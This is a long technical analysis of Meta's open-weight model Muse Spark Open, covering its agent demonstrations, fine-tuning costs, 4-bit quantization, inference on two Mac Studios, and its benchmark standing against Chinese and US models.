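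The Ice Cubes task is close to ordinary software work. The agent had to navigate a real codebase that Meta hadn't written for the task. Building the app checked for certain kinds of errors, but a successful build doesn't show that the new features work well or that the project's maintainers would accept the code. The codebase is also public, so the model may have seen some of it in training.

The video task tests a wider range of abilities, since the model had to interpret images and operate a program made for people. But no automatic test can check whether it chose the strongest moments. Meta doesn't say whether the agent clicked through Resolve's menus or used its scripting interface, which would be much easier for a language model.

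Both demonstrations show that the model can do this kind of work at least once, but not how often it succeeds. Meta says it tested "a range of agentic workflows" and describes these two, without giving the number of attempts, the time they took or how often a person had to help. Even if the model made only one attempt at each task, one success in one try is statistically compatible with a success rate as low as 5 percent.

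### Training the model further with TorchTitan

TorchTitan supports two main ways of adapting Muse Spark Open to a company's work. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects examples of good work, such as sessions in which an agent fixed a bug in the company's code, and adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to produce the same steps. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the results (by running tests, for instance), and the training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The second method doesn't need example solutions, but it needs a reliable score and takes more computing because the model has to generate the attempts. Either method can weaken the refusals that Meta trained into the model.

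In reinforcement learning, developers often generate the attempts with one program and update the weights with another. Small rounding differences between the two can change the probabilities of tokens. This matters especially for a mixture of experts, where a rounding difference can send a token to a different expert if the choice is close. TorchTitan's new component for reinforcement learning, TitanRL, uses the same model code for both jobs. *TorchTitan Update* (Simpson, 2026) reports that generation and training compute identical probabilities in some configurations.

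Full training requires far more hardware than a small company would have in its office. It ordinarily takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter to hold the weights, their gradients and the optimizer's records, which comes to about 13 terabytes for 816 billion parameters. NVIDIA's GB300 systems have 288 gigabytes per GPU, so holding all this would take 46 GPUs, not counting the memory needed for the text itself.

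LoRA, which TorchTitan also supports, needs less memory because it freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. For a table of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, a typical addition has 0.4 percent as many numbers. The frozen weights still take up 1.6 terabytes at two bytes each, which requires at least six GPUs. Reinforcement learning usually needs a second copy of the weights to generate the attempts.

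Real projects use more than the minimum. Simpson reports TitanRL test runs on 20 and 40 GB300 GPUs for a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, less than one-twentieth the size of Muse Spark Open.

At the other end of the scale, the legal software company Harvey tuned Kimi K3 for long legal tasks, as described in its *Tenet Research Preview*. The training took two months and about 150 NVIDIA B300 GPUs, according to *OpenAI投资的美国AI公司转用中国开源模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Fireworks AI, which worked with Harvey and sells the training service they used, says the tuned model completed almost twice as many legal tasks that it hadn't seen in training. It also improved on other agent benchmarks. A similar project with Muse Spark Open, a much smaller model, should need less hardware, but the gain could be larger or smaller.

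### Early reports from developers

So far, few developers have published detailed accounts of using or tuning Muse Spark Open. Two days after the release, in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) judged it "good enough" for the growing demand for open models that can run agents. Lambert, a researcher who follows open models closely, also predicted that many people would build on it.

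Most of the other evidence concerns the hosted models. Willison tried 1.2 in August with his usual test, a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, and found a small improvement over 1.1. He took the release as further evidence that handling long sequences of tool calls is now the most important ability in a model, but a single drawing can't test that ability. The chief executive of Replit, a coding platform, praises Muse Spark as a "complete agentic foundation", but the quote appears on Meta's own site.

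As of October 12, three days before the open release, Amplifying had counted 568 public code changes on GitHub credited to Muse Code, which ranked 29th among the agents in Amplifying's index. The count misses private projects and any changes that developers didn't label, so actual use must be higher.

Vals AI has tested the open model itself as an agent. On October 30, the model ranked second on the legal test, just behind Gemini 4 Argon, completing 25 percent of the tasks.

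## Running the model on two Mac Studios

Meta ran its two desktop demonstrations on a pair of Mac Studios, Apple's compact computers for professional work. Each had an M5 Ultra chip and 512 GB of memory. The model fits on such a pair only after quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Apple measured 25 tokens per second on two machines, about a quarter of the speed Artificial Analysis measured for hosted copies.

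### Storing a weight in 4 bits

Meta's full-precision files use 16 bits per weight and total 1.63 terabytes. Meta also made a smaller version in NVFP4, an NVIDIA format that uses 4 bits per weight.

Four bits can represent only 16 values. In NVFP4 these are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. Most weights in a language model are far smaller than 1, so the format also needs scaling factors. It divides the weights into blocks of 16 and stores one scaling factor for each block. To recover a weight, the software multiplies its 4-bit value by the block's factor. r0b0tlab's *Muse Glimmer 30B NVFP4* notes the block size of 16 for a converted copy of Meta's smaller open model.

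Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.12. A factor of 0.02 turns it into 6, the largest value available. Four of the block's weights might then come out like this:

| Original weight | Divided by 0.02 | Nearest 4-bit value | Recovered weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.120 | 6.0 | 6 | 0.120 |
| 0.052 | 2.6 | 3 | 0.060 |
| 0.031 | 1.55 | 1.5 | 0.030 |
| −0.004 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The second weight is now 15 percent too large, and the last has become zero. Models usually still work fairly well with such errors, because each layer adds up thousands of products and many of the errors cancel out. Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA on Mac* (2026), the source of the speed figures for the Macs, measures speed and power use but not the quality of the answers. It therefore doesn't show how much the errors affect Muse Spark Open. The version that runs on the Macs may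 score somewhat lower on benchmarks than the 16-bit model.

### The memory sum

At exactly 4 bits each, the weights would take up 408 GB, but Apple puts the NVFP4 version at about 493 GB. Part of the gap comes from the 8-bit scaling factor stored for every 16 weights, which adds half a bit per weight and brings the total to 459 GB.

The other 34 GB probably come from weights that Meta left at 16 bits. Developers often do this with the parts of a model that every token passes through, since an error there affects every token. A 16-bit weight takes 11.5 bits more than a quantized one, so 34 GB corresponds to about 24 billion weights, or 3 percent of the model. That is roughly the share of parameters outside the experts, which is consistent with Meta storing the experts in 4 bits and nearly everything else in 16, but doesn't prove it.

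Muse Glimmer shows the same effect more strongly. A quarter of its 59.6 GB would be 14.9 GB, but dudeman2512's *Muse Glimmer 30B NVFP4* reports 22 GB for a converted copy. Scaling factors explain only about 2 GB of the difference.

At 493 GB, Muse Spark Open would leave 19 GB free on a 512 GB machine. That has to hold macOS, other programs and the KV cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens. If the inference engine keeps every entry, the cache alone takes up about 16 GB at 65,536 tokens. Apple concludes that the model can't fit on one machine. A version with 3-bit weights could fit, since it would take up 306 GB before scaling factors, but its rounding errors would be larger.

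Two Mac Studios have 1,024 GB of memory combined, which leaves about 530 GB after loading the weights. That is enough for the 266 GB cache of a full million-token context, so speed limits long contexts more than memory does.

### Unified memory and the cable between the machines

In an ordinary PC, the graphics card has its own memory, about 32 GB on a top consumer card. It would take 16 such cards to hold the 4-bit weights. In an Apple chip, the processor and GPU share a single pool of memory, which Apple calls unified memory. Meta says the M5 Ultra's GPU can use up to 512 GB of it.

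The model runs on Macs using MLX, Apple's open-source array framework. An array framework does calculations on large tables of numbers, and inference consists mostly of these calculations. To coordinate several Macs, MLX can use JACCL, an Apple library that sends data between machines and combines their results.

The data travels over Thunderbolt 5 cables using remote direct memory access (RDMA). On a normal network connection, the operating systems at both ends handle every message, which adds delay. RDMA lets one machine write directly into the other's memory. *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio* reports that it cut the delay from 300 microseconds to under 50 on an older cluster that Apple lent to Geerling. Apple introduced the feature in macOS 26.2, according to *exo*, a summary of a program for linking Macs, and users have to turn it on from recovery mode.

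The two Macs have the capacity but not the speed of the "one supercomputer with a terabyte of unified memory" that Meta compares them to. Each chip reads its own memory at 1.2 terabytes per second, while a Thunderbolt 5 cable normally carries about 10 gigabytes per second in each direction, less than a hundredth as much. The software therefore has to keep the weights in each Mac's own memory and send only small intermediate results over the cable.

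### Two ways to split the model

The simpler method is pipeline splitting, which gives each machine half of the layers. With 62 layers, it would produce a token like this:

1. The first Mac runs the token's vector through layers 1 to 31.
2. It sends the resulting vector of 8,192 numbers to the second Mac.
3. The second Mac runs layers 32 to 62 and picks the next token.
4. It sends that token back, and the process starts again.

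Apple calls this method "extremely simple to implement", and it needs only about 16 kilobytes of communication per token. But each Mac sits idle while the other works, so a pair writes a single answer no faster than one Mac would if it had enough memory. Pipelining can keep both Macs busy when there are several answers to write, or when a long prompt is processed in pieces, with the second Mac working on one piece while the first starts on the next.

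Tensor splitting gives each machine a share of every layer instead. LocalAI's *(experimental) MLX Distributed Inference* describes each machine as holding all the layers, but with the weights inside them divided up. In the usual version, a layer works as follows:

1. Both Macs start with the same vector.
2. Each computes half of the attention heads.
3. They exchange their partial results and add them up.
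4. Each does half of the work for the chosen experts.
5. They exchange and add again, so that both have the finished vector for the next layer.

This works because a layer's multiplications produce long lists of numbers to add up, and the machines can divide that work. If the sum is 1×5 + 2×6 + 3×7 + 4×8, one Mac can calculate the first two products and add them to get 17, while the other does the same with the last two and gets 53. They then need to exchange only those two numbers to reach 70.

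Both Macs now work at the same time, and each reads only half of the active weights. The drawback is that they must exchange data twice per layer, or 124 times per token. At 50 microseconds each, these exchanges take about 6 milliseconds per token. Without RDMA, each could take 300 microseconds, for a total of 37 milliseconds. That would nearly double the 40 milliseconds the pair takes to generate a token.

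### Apple's speed tests

In Apple's test, the 4-bit model had a context of 8,192 tokens and wrote 128 more. With tensor splitting, Apple reports these speeds:

| Mac Studios | Tokens per second | Time per token | Time to write 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.99 | 40.0 ms | 5.1 s |
| 4 | 36.73 | 27.2 ms | 3.5 s |

Doubling the number of machines raised the speed by only 47 percent, less than other models have gained. *exo* gives typical speedups of 1.8 times on two machines and 3.2 times on four, so going from two to four would raise the speed by 78 percent.

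Writing speed doesn't include the wait before the first token. During this wait, the model processes the whole prompt and builds the KV cache, as Willison explains in *NVIDIA DGX Spark + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference*. The speed of this stage depends mainly on how fast the chip can calculate, whereas writing speed depends mainly on how fast the chip can read memory. Voorhees (2026) reports in *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an Over 800 Billion Parameter Model* that splitting work across Macs also shortens the wait, with the first token arriving up to 1.8 times as fast when the context is very large.

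The M5 Ultra improves on its predecessor, the M3 Ultra, mainly in how fast it processes prompts. In Apple's tests of two smaller models on a single Mac, the new chip produced the first token up to 4.6 times as fast and generated text about 1.6 times as fast. Apple also sold the M3 Ultra with 512 GB of memory, so two of the older machines can hold Muse Spark Open, but they should generate text noticeably more slowly and take much longer to process long prompts.

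### The limit set by memory bandwidth

To write a token, the machines have to read every active weight from memory at least once. This sets an upper limit on speed. If $n$ machines share the work equally, each reads $B$ bytes per second, and a token requires $W$ bytes of weights, then

$$\text{maximum tokens per second} = \frac{nB}{W}$$

$B$ is 1.2 terabytes per second. $W$ depends on which weights Meta quantized. If all 42 billion active parameters take up 4.5 bits each, $W$ is about 24 GB. The memory sum suggests a higher figure, with only the experts quantized. About 25 billion of the active parameters are in the experts and would take up 14 GB. The other 17 billion would take up 34 GB at 16 bits each, which would make $W$ about 48 GB.

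| | Two Macs | Four Macs |
|---|---|---|
| Limit if all active weights take 4.5 bits | 102 tokens/s | 203 tokens/s |
| Limit if only the experts are quantized | 50 tokens/s | 100 tokens/s |
| Apple's measurement | 25 tokens/s | 37 tokens/s |

Even against the lower limit, two Macs reach only half the possible speed, and four reach 37 percent. The Macs spend some of the lost time exchanging data. Each chip also has to start hundreds of small calculations per token, and chips rarely reach their full memory bandwidth when they read scattered pieces such as eight experts out of 256.

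Apple's two results allow a rough estimate of the time per token that extra machines can't reduce. If part of the time is fixed and the rest is divided evenly among the machines, the fixed part is 14 milliseconds and the divisible part is 51 milliseconds on one Mac, 26 on two and 13 on four. Reading 48 GB at full speed would take one machine 40 milliseconds, so memory bandwidth could explain most of the divisible part. The fixed part takes up more than half of the time on four Macs. If it stayed the same, no number of machines could exceed about 69 tokens per second. However, two data points can't confirm a formula with two unknowns, and the fixed part could grow with the cluster.

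### What five seconds of writing says about a long session

Two Macs generate roughly 19 words per second, which is well above average human reading speed. Apple makes the same comparison for four Macs. Reading speed is less relevant for agents, because nobody needs to read most of what an agent writes, including its reasoning. Two Macs take almost seven minutes to generate ten thousand tokens of reasoning.

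Suppose an agent calls the model 200 times in a coding session. Each time, the model writes 500 tokens and the harness adds 500 tokens of tool results, so the history grows to 200,000 tokens. At the speeds Apple measured, writing the model's 100,000 tokens alone takes 67 minutes on two Macs and 45 minutes on four. It takes 16 minutes at the 102 tokens per second that Artificial Analysis measured for hosted copies.

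These times assume that the speed at 8,192 tokens stays constant, but a growing context slows the model because it has to read the cache as well as the weights. If the local layers discard old entries, the cache reaches about 13 GB at 200,000 tokens. Reading it on two Macs adds 5 or 6 milliseconds per token, which lowers the speed to about 22 tokens per second. At a million tokens, the speed would be about 15 tokens per second.

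Those estimates are optimistic, since they count only the time spent reading memory. A benchmark on the site of oMLX, a program for running models on Macs, shows a much steeper decline. A small model on an older laptop chip, the M3 Max, generated 64 tokens per second at a context of 8,000 tokens, 36 at 64,000 and 10 at 128,000. It also took 110 seconds to process the 64,000-token prompt. Muse Spark Open has a different design and far better hardware, so these numbers don't apply to it directly, but they show that speed at a short context is a poor guide to speed at a long one.

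If the inference engine keeps the cache, an agent only has to process new material at each call, along with the summary after each compaction and the context of every subagent. iClarified reports that MLX can run requests from several subagents together, which makes better use of the chip but slows each request down. In the oMLX benchmark, eight simultaneous requests produced 2.7 times as many tokens per second as a single request, so each ran at about a third of its normal speed.

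### Price and availability

Apple announced the 512 GB version of the M5 Ultra Mac Studio before it was ready to ship. Voorhees expected it at the end of the year, but *Muse Spark Open* (Fernandez, 2026) says that Apple planned to have it available by the end of October and, as of October 21, had neither delivered it nor set its price. People who downloaded the model in its first week therefore couldn't reproduce Meta's setup with new machines.

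Fernandez gives $10,998 as the minimum for two M5 Ultra Mac Studios, based on the cheapest version at $5,499, but this excludes the memory upgrade that the model requires. Voorhees says the 256 GB version with 2 terabytes of storage costs over $11,000, so a pair with twice that memory will almost certainly cost more than $22,000.

Two 256 GB machines aren't enough, since they have only 512 GB between them. Four have the same terabyte of memory as Meta's pair and should be able to run the model, but would cost somewhat over $44,000. Enthusiasts have already spent similar amounts. Creative Strategies' *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* describes a setup with previous-generation machines.

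Electricity adds little to the cost. Apple measured a peak of about 300 watts for one M5 Ultra machine running smaller models. Writing a million tokens takes 11 hours. If the two machines together draw 600 watts, that uses 6.7 kilowatt-hours, which costs about $1 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

### Compared with GPU servers and hosted use

GPU servers run the same weights much faster. NVIDIA claims up to 600 tokens per second for each user on its GB300 NVL72, a cabinet with 72 GPUs. That is 24 times the speed of two Macs, although it is a vendor's best case. The system can also serve many users at once, generating up to 50,000 tokens per second on each GPU. The two peaks probably come from different settings, because serving more users at once usually slows each user's responses.

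A company can also use a smaller server. Fernandez reports that Meta recommends at least 700 GB of GPU memory for the 4-bit version and 2 TB for the 16-bit one. Hugging Face tested the 4-bit version on eight B200 GPUs and the 16-bit version on 32 H200 GPUs. Two Mac Studios have more than enough memory for the 4-bit version by this standard, but they have much less bandwidth. A B200 reads its memory at about 8 TB per second, so eight of them have more than 25 times the combined bandwidth of two M5 Ultras.

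Most individual users would find it cheaper to pay a host to run the model. According to Fernandez, Together AI, Fireworks and OpenRouter all charged $1.25 per million input tokens, $4.25 per million output tokens, and $0.15 per million tokens of input that the host had already processed and stored. The 200-call session above would cost about $3.60, mostly for rereading the stored history. Someone who ran eight such sessions every working day would take about three years to spend $22,000.

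A pair of Macs makes more sense for work with data that must stay on site. *Apple und Meta machen gemeinsame Sache* (Ben, 2026) gives confidential documents and sensitive company data as examples. The owner also pays nothing extra to run an agent overnight, when a speed of 25 tokens per second matters less. Fernandez suggests buying hardware only when the workload is steady and the company already has the expertise to maintain the machines.

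The speeds in press reports come from Apple rather than independent tests. KMUG's *맥 스튜디오 4대로 8,160억 매개변수 AI 모델 구동…초당 36토큰 넘어* (2026), published a month after the release, still relies on Apple's test. Outside users have shown that the general method works with other models. UMFT's *Project Report* (2026) describes how a Romanian university linked four Mac Studios by Thunderbolt 5 into a stable cluster that could use both kinds of splitting. The university also kept a separate Ethernet network so that the machines could find and monitor one another, which Meta's description of two computers acting as one omits.

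### What Meta and Apple each contributed

The two companies often clash over privacy and App Store rules, and Ben calls their cooperation surprising. AppleInsider's *Unlikely Apple & Meta team-up brings powerful & local AI* (2026) makes the same point in its title. Meta supplied the model, its 4-bit weights and the demonstrations. Apple supplied the computers, the link connecting them, and MLX. It also ran the speed tests and released a new version of MLX on the same day as the model. Ben reports that Apple helped Meta optimize the model for the Mac Studio, but Meta's announcement doesn't specify which company wrote which parts of the code.

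Meta stood to gain by showing that an 816-billion-parameter model can run without a data center, and Apple by showing that its most expensive desktop computers can do something an ordinary PC can't. Interest in local AI was already raising demand for Macs, according to iClarified.

Meta calls Muse Spark Open "the first model in its class to run on your desktop" using two M5 Ultra Mac Studios and the latest MLX. Taken literally, this is a small claim, because the computers and that version of MLX were both new. Meta also makes the much larger claim that the release brings "leading agentic capabilities to your desktop for the first time".

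If "class" refers to size, the larger claim is wrong. *exo* lists two Chinese models that had already run on four M3 Ultra Mac Studios: DeepSeek v3.1, with 671 billion parameters, and Kimi K2 Thinking. The cluster Creative Strategies described ran a trillion-parameter model. iClarified reports that Apple showed in June how to spread a 1.6-trillion-parameter model over several Macs. Needing only two machines isn't new in principle either, since a trillion parameters at 4.5 bits each take up about 560 GB, which two of the older 512 GB Macs could hold.

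The claim is easier to defend if "class" refers to ability, but then it depends on how Muse Spark Open compares with other models that fit on the same hardware. GLM 5.3 is the obvious model to compare it with, since its weights would take about 420 GB at 4.5 bits per weight. Kimi K3 would need almost 1.6 terabytes at this precision, so it can't run on two Mac Studios.

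## Is it the most capable? Scores against Chinese and US models

Muse Spark Open scores 39 on a widely used independent ranking, behind GLM 5.3 at 45 and Kimi K3 at 44. GLM 5.3 should fit on the same pair of Macs. Muse Spark Open's closest American open-weight competitor at the time of its release was Inkling, which scored 26.

Wang called Muse Spark Open the most capable *US* open-weight model, and on these scores it was, by a wide margin. It wasn't the most capable in the world, because GLM 5.3 scored higher. GLM 5.3 also came out two months earlier, which weakens Meta's claim to have brought leading abilities to the desktop for the first time. A narrower claim is that Muse Spark Open is the best open model for a particular kind of work. It does seem unusually good at calling outside tools, though most of the evidence comes from Meta.

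### The October scores

The ranking is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, which runs every model through the same tests and computes a weighted average of the results on a scale from 0 to 100. The firm replaces tests every few months as models get better at them, and Muse Spark Open came out during version 4.3. In that version, agent tasks and general abilities each counted for 30 percent of the score, and coding and scientific reasoning for 20 percent each, according to an announcement by the firm archived by the newsletter The Code. Tests with private tasks or answers made up 45 percent of the total. This limits how much a developer can gain by training on the answers, which critics accused Meta of doing with Llama 4.

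| Model | Country | Index, version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | China | 45 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 44 |
| Qwen3.8 | China | 40 |
| Muse Spark Open | US | 39 |
| Inkling | US | 26 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | US | 23 |

The index scores come from Artificial Analysis and are easy to confuse with the benchmark results Meta published with the model. Aleinikov, who compares Muse Spark Open with GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, takes the index scores from Artificial Analysis's own pages and reports Meta's results separately.

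Muse Spark Open scores one and a half times as high as Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, and Lambert calls Meta's model the strongest American open model "by quite some margin".

The one-point gap to Qwen3.8 is too small to mean much, since published scores can later shift by more than that. *Meta Sparks A Price War*, from DeepLearning.AI, gave the closed Muse Spark 1.1 a score of 51, but in September Artificial Analysis (2026) listed the same model's July score as 53. The six-point gap to GLM 5.3 is harder to dismiss. Lambert also places Muse Spark Open behind GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, above the older GLM 5.2 and close to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

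### The late-October revision

In the last days of October, Artificial Analysis moved to version 5.0 of the index, and it has since made a minor update, 5.0.1. The new version has four categories that count for a quarter each. Artificial Analysis describes the nine tests in its methodology:

| Category | Test | Weight | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | Produce the files for 91 tasks from multi-week business projects |
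| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Complete 657 office workflows in simulated apps such as Gmail and Salesforce |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 5% | Complete 100 tasks based on long professional documents |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Make 132 changes to open-source projects |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Complete 66 tasks by running commands in a terminal |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Complete 70 science tasks in a terminal |
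| Science | CritPt | 10% | Solve 40 hard problems from physics research |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 15% | Answer 3,000 factual questions, or decline to answer |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 10% | Answer 1,000 very difficult exam questions |

The scoring rules affect the result as much as the choice of tests. In AutomationBench-AA, a model gets no credit for a task if it breaks a single guardrail, such as a rule against changing a particular record, even if it did everything else correctly. FrontierCode also gives zero for a code change that fails any essential check.

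AA-Briefcase has no right answers to count. A panel of AI models from three companies judges the work, partly by comparing two models' files for the same task. The firm turns the results into an Elo rating, the system that ranks chess players by whom they beat, and then converts the rating to a fraction between 0 and 1:

$$\text{Briefcase score} = \frac{\text{Elo} - 500}{2000}$$

Muse Ember, for example, has an Elo of 1521, which gives it a score of 0.51. The test has a weight of 15 percent, so it adds 7.7 points to Ember's total of 36.

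Ember's results also show that a model can gain points on the index by declining to answer. AA-Omniscience contributes two scores, one for accuracy (10 percent of the index) and one for avoiding hallucination (5 percent). The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model doesn't answer correctly, including those it declines. According to Artificial Analysis, Ember answers 21.1 percent of the questions correctly but declines 64 percent, so its hallucination rate is 17.4 percent. It gets 2.1 points for accuracy and 4.1 for avoiding hallucination, so a model may rank above another that answers more questions correctly.

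Scores from different versions of the Artificial Analysis index aren't comparable, so a lower score on a newer version doesn't mean that a model got worse. Muse Spark 1.3 at maximum effort scored 62 in September, but Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* page now gives it 37. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, had 38 when Lambert wrote about it in mid-October, and Raschka lists it at 26 on version 5.0. Earlier revisions had similar effects. Muse Spark 1.2 had 57 in August but 40 by October, only one point ahead of Muse Spark Open.

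Scores from the old and new versions of the index aren't directly comparable. Meta's closed Muse Wonder scores 44 on the new version and GLM 5.3 scored 45 on the old one, which doesn't show that GLM 5.3 is the better model.

These are some of the scores on version 5:

| Model | Weights | Index, version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder (max) | closed | 44 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | closed | 37 |
| Muse Ember (max) | closed | 36 |
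| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max) | open | 33 |
| Mistral Large 4 | announced as open | 26 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | open | 20 |

Rescoring older models takes time, and on November 2 Raschka's gallery had version 5.0 totals for only 15 of the 87 models it could match to a page at Artificial Analysis. Muse Spark Open's score on the new scale can still be estimated. In October it scored within a point of Mistral Large 4, and Muse Spark 1.3 is a more advanced model built on the same base. A score between the mid-twenties and 37 would fit both facts, as well as Lambert's comparison with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. This range is rough because the new tests may suit Muse Spark Open better or worse than the old ones did.

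### US open-weight models since October

Reflection, an American startup, announced its first model, Beam, in the same week as Muse Spark Open. Lambert describes Meta's model as the smarter of the two, and Meta released its weights first. Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini on November 20. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives it a score of 20 on the new index, six points below Mistral Large 4. The firm praises the model for how much it can do with few active parameters, which is a different goal from being the most capable.

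Neither model appears to have overtaken Muse Spark Open, so Wang's claim still seems to hold in early December. The claim was easier to meet than it sounds because the American competition was weak. Lambert writes that without Muse Spark Open and Beam, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would be ahead of the best Western one.

Worldwide, Muse Spark Open has fallen further behind. Eight days after Muse Spark Open's release, Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, which entered the index fourth among all open and closed models. Artificial Analysis (2026) said the new model "will lead open weights models".

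### Coding, tool use and office work

Meta's table has results for four kinds of agent work. Muse Spark Open does much better on some than on others, and a combined score can hide these differences.

Terminal-Bench gives an agent a goal, such as building a program from source code or fixing a broken server, and a computer it can operate only by typing commands. Automatic tests check the result. On version 2.1, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 percent, compared with 85.0 for Kimi K3, 83.9 for GLM 5.3 and 82.0 for Qwen3.8. Muse Spark Open failed 23.6 percent of the time and Kimi K3 failed 15.0 percent, so Muse Spark Open failed about 57 percent more often.

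DeepSWE, another coding test, has an agent carry out software engineering tasks. Muse Spark Open scored 60 percent, again behind the leading Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, according to Aleinikov. Coding is one of the two purposes Meta says it built the model for.

MCP-Atlas tests how well a model uses tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside software such as a calendar or a database. The model gets a request in ordinary language that doesn't name the tools it needs. It has to find the right ones among many, call several in a sensible order and combine the results into an answer. Muse Spark Open scored 89.2 percent and Qwen3.8 came next with 84.5, so Muse Spark Open had 30 percent fewer failures.

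JobBench tests agents on professional work tasks. Muse Spark Open came first here too, with 61.8 percent, but GLM 5.3 had 61.4.

Whether such margins mean anything depends on how many attempts lie behind them. If two models succeed at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ over $n$ attempts each, chance alone gives the difference between their scores a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

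A margin of about two standard errors is the usual minimum for taking a difference seriously. Solving for $n$ gives the number of attempts that each margin requires:

| Test and rival | Margin | Attempts needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Kimi K3 | −8.6 | 160 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, GLM 5.3 | −7.5 | 215 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Qwen3.8 | −5.6 | 400 |
| MCP-Atlas, Qwen3.8 | +4.7 | 400 |
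| JobBench, GLM 5.3 | +0.4 | 114,000 |

According to a description of an earlier version, *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a typical run makes five attempts at each of 89 tasks, or 445 attempts. If Meta made a similar number, the losses to Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 are clear and the loss to Qwen3.8 is borderline. The formula understates the uncertainty because it treats every attempt as independent, while five attempts at one task tend to succeed or fail together. MCP-Atlas has about 1,000 tasks, so chance probably doesn't explain the lead there. No agent benchmark has anywhere near 114,000 attempts, and JobBench is a tie.

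The MCP-Atlas benchmark comes from Scale AI, Wang's former company, which Meta partly owns. These ties aren't evidence of cheating, but a test from a company with no stake in the result would be more convincing.

Some independent results are consistent with this, such as the model's second place on Vals AI's legal test. Two of Meta's closed models, Muse Wonder and Muse Ember, also match OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on AutomationBench-AA at about 68 percent, even though Ember scores far below Wonder on the overall index. Operating other software seems to be a strength of the Muse family, and it predates the open model, since Muse Spark 1.1 led MCP-Atlas and JobBench in July.

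The Intelligence Index is little use for judging how well a model handles images, audio and video. Its tests are mostly English text, with images in a few, and Artificial Analysis measures visual reasoning and speech separately. Aleinikov lists audio and video input among Muse Spark Open's advantages over GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3. A company that wants an agent to work through recorded meetings may have good reason to choose Muse Spark Open regardless of its total score.

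### One model, several scores

Meta reports lower Terminal-Bench scores for GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 than their developers, Z.ai and Moonshot, do. The test is the same, but Meta ran both models in its own harness.

A harness can change a model's score because it determines which tools the model gets, how the instructions describe them, how many steps the model may take, and what happens when the history grows too long. A model that learned to edit files with one command may make more mistakes with another. Time limits can also affect scores. In 15 minutes, a model that writes 102 tokens per second can produce about 92,000 tokens, while one that writes 43 can produce about 39,000. The slower model might fail a task it would have completed with another ten minutes.

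Meta's closed models give an idea of the size of the effect, because both Meta and Artificial Analysis ran them on Terminal-Bench 2.1:

| Model | Meta's result | Artificial Analysis's result |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 82.9% | 80% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 88.8% | 85% |

Tenten points out that the 88.8 percent figure comes from Meta's internal evaluation framework. Meta's results are three to four points higher in both cases. This could be partly luck, but the difference is close to the 5.6 points that separate Muse Spark Open from Qwen3.8.

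Testing all the models with one harness keeps the tools constant, so differences in their scores depend more on the models themselves. But if one of the developers made the harness, its own model has probably had more practice with it. Letting each developer use its own harness produces scores closer to what customers would get, but it also lets each developer tune its setup to the test. A neutral harness avoids some of these problems. Meta used mini-swe-agent, a very simple public harness, for Muse Spark 1.3's DeepSWE score.

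Meta used to report its rivals' scores more generously. In April, Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* said that the company reported the better of a rival's published score and Meta's reproduction. For coding and agent benchmarks, it used the published scores and ran its own tests only when there were none. Under that rule, the October table would have shown higher Terminal-Bench scores for GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, and Muse Spark Open would have been further behind.

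Meta's harness could also have lowered other models' scores on the tests that Muse Spark Open won. If it lowered GLM 5.3's JobBench score by just half a point, GLM 5.3 would be ahead without that handicap. The MCP-Atlas lead is too large for a small handicap to explain, though one of four or five points might.

Muse Spark Open scored 6.5 points lower on Terminal-Bench 2.1 than its parent, Muse Spark 1.2, did in August. The two models are close on other tests. On DeepSWE the open model scored 60 percent and the parent 59.3, and on the Intelligence Index they are one point apart. Lambert writes that many observers suspected the additional safety training of having "broken" the model, but general damage would have lowered those scores too. Meta may have changed its harness or settings between August and October, or the open model may refuse some of the Terminal-Bench tasks that involve computer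 security.

Results can also vary depending on where users run the model. ModelIndex's *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* (2026) shows that at least two hosts, Baseten and Nebius, serve the 4-bit version, whose rounded weights may make it less accurate. On November 9, Artificial Analysis added the model to its Endpoint Accuracy Index, a separate measure for hosted copies.

### Cost per task and speed

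Muse Spark Open is much cheaper to use than the models that score higher. In October, the average task in the Intelligence Index cost $0.84 with Muse Spark Open, $2.01 with GLM 5.3 and $2.00 with Kimi K3. Muse Spark Open has almost the same price per token as GLM 5.3, and Aleinikov attributes its lower cost per task to generating about half as many tokens.

Halving a model's output can cut the bill by more than half, because hosts charge for the model to reread the history at every call, although at a reduced rate. Artificial Analysis notes that this reread history, called cached input, makes up most of the cost in its agent tests.

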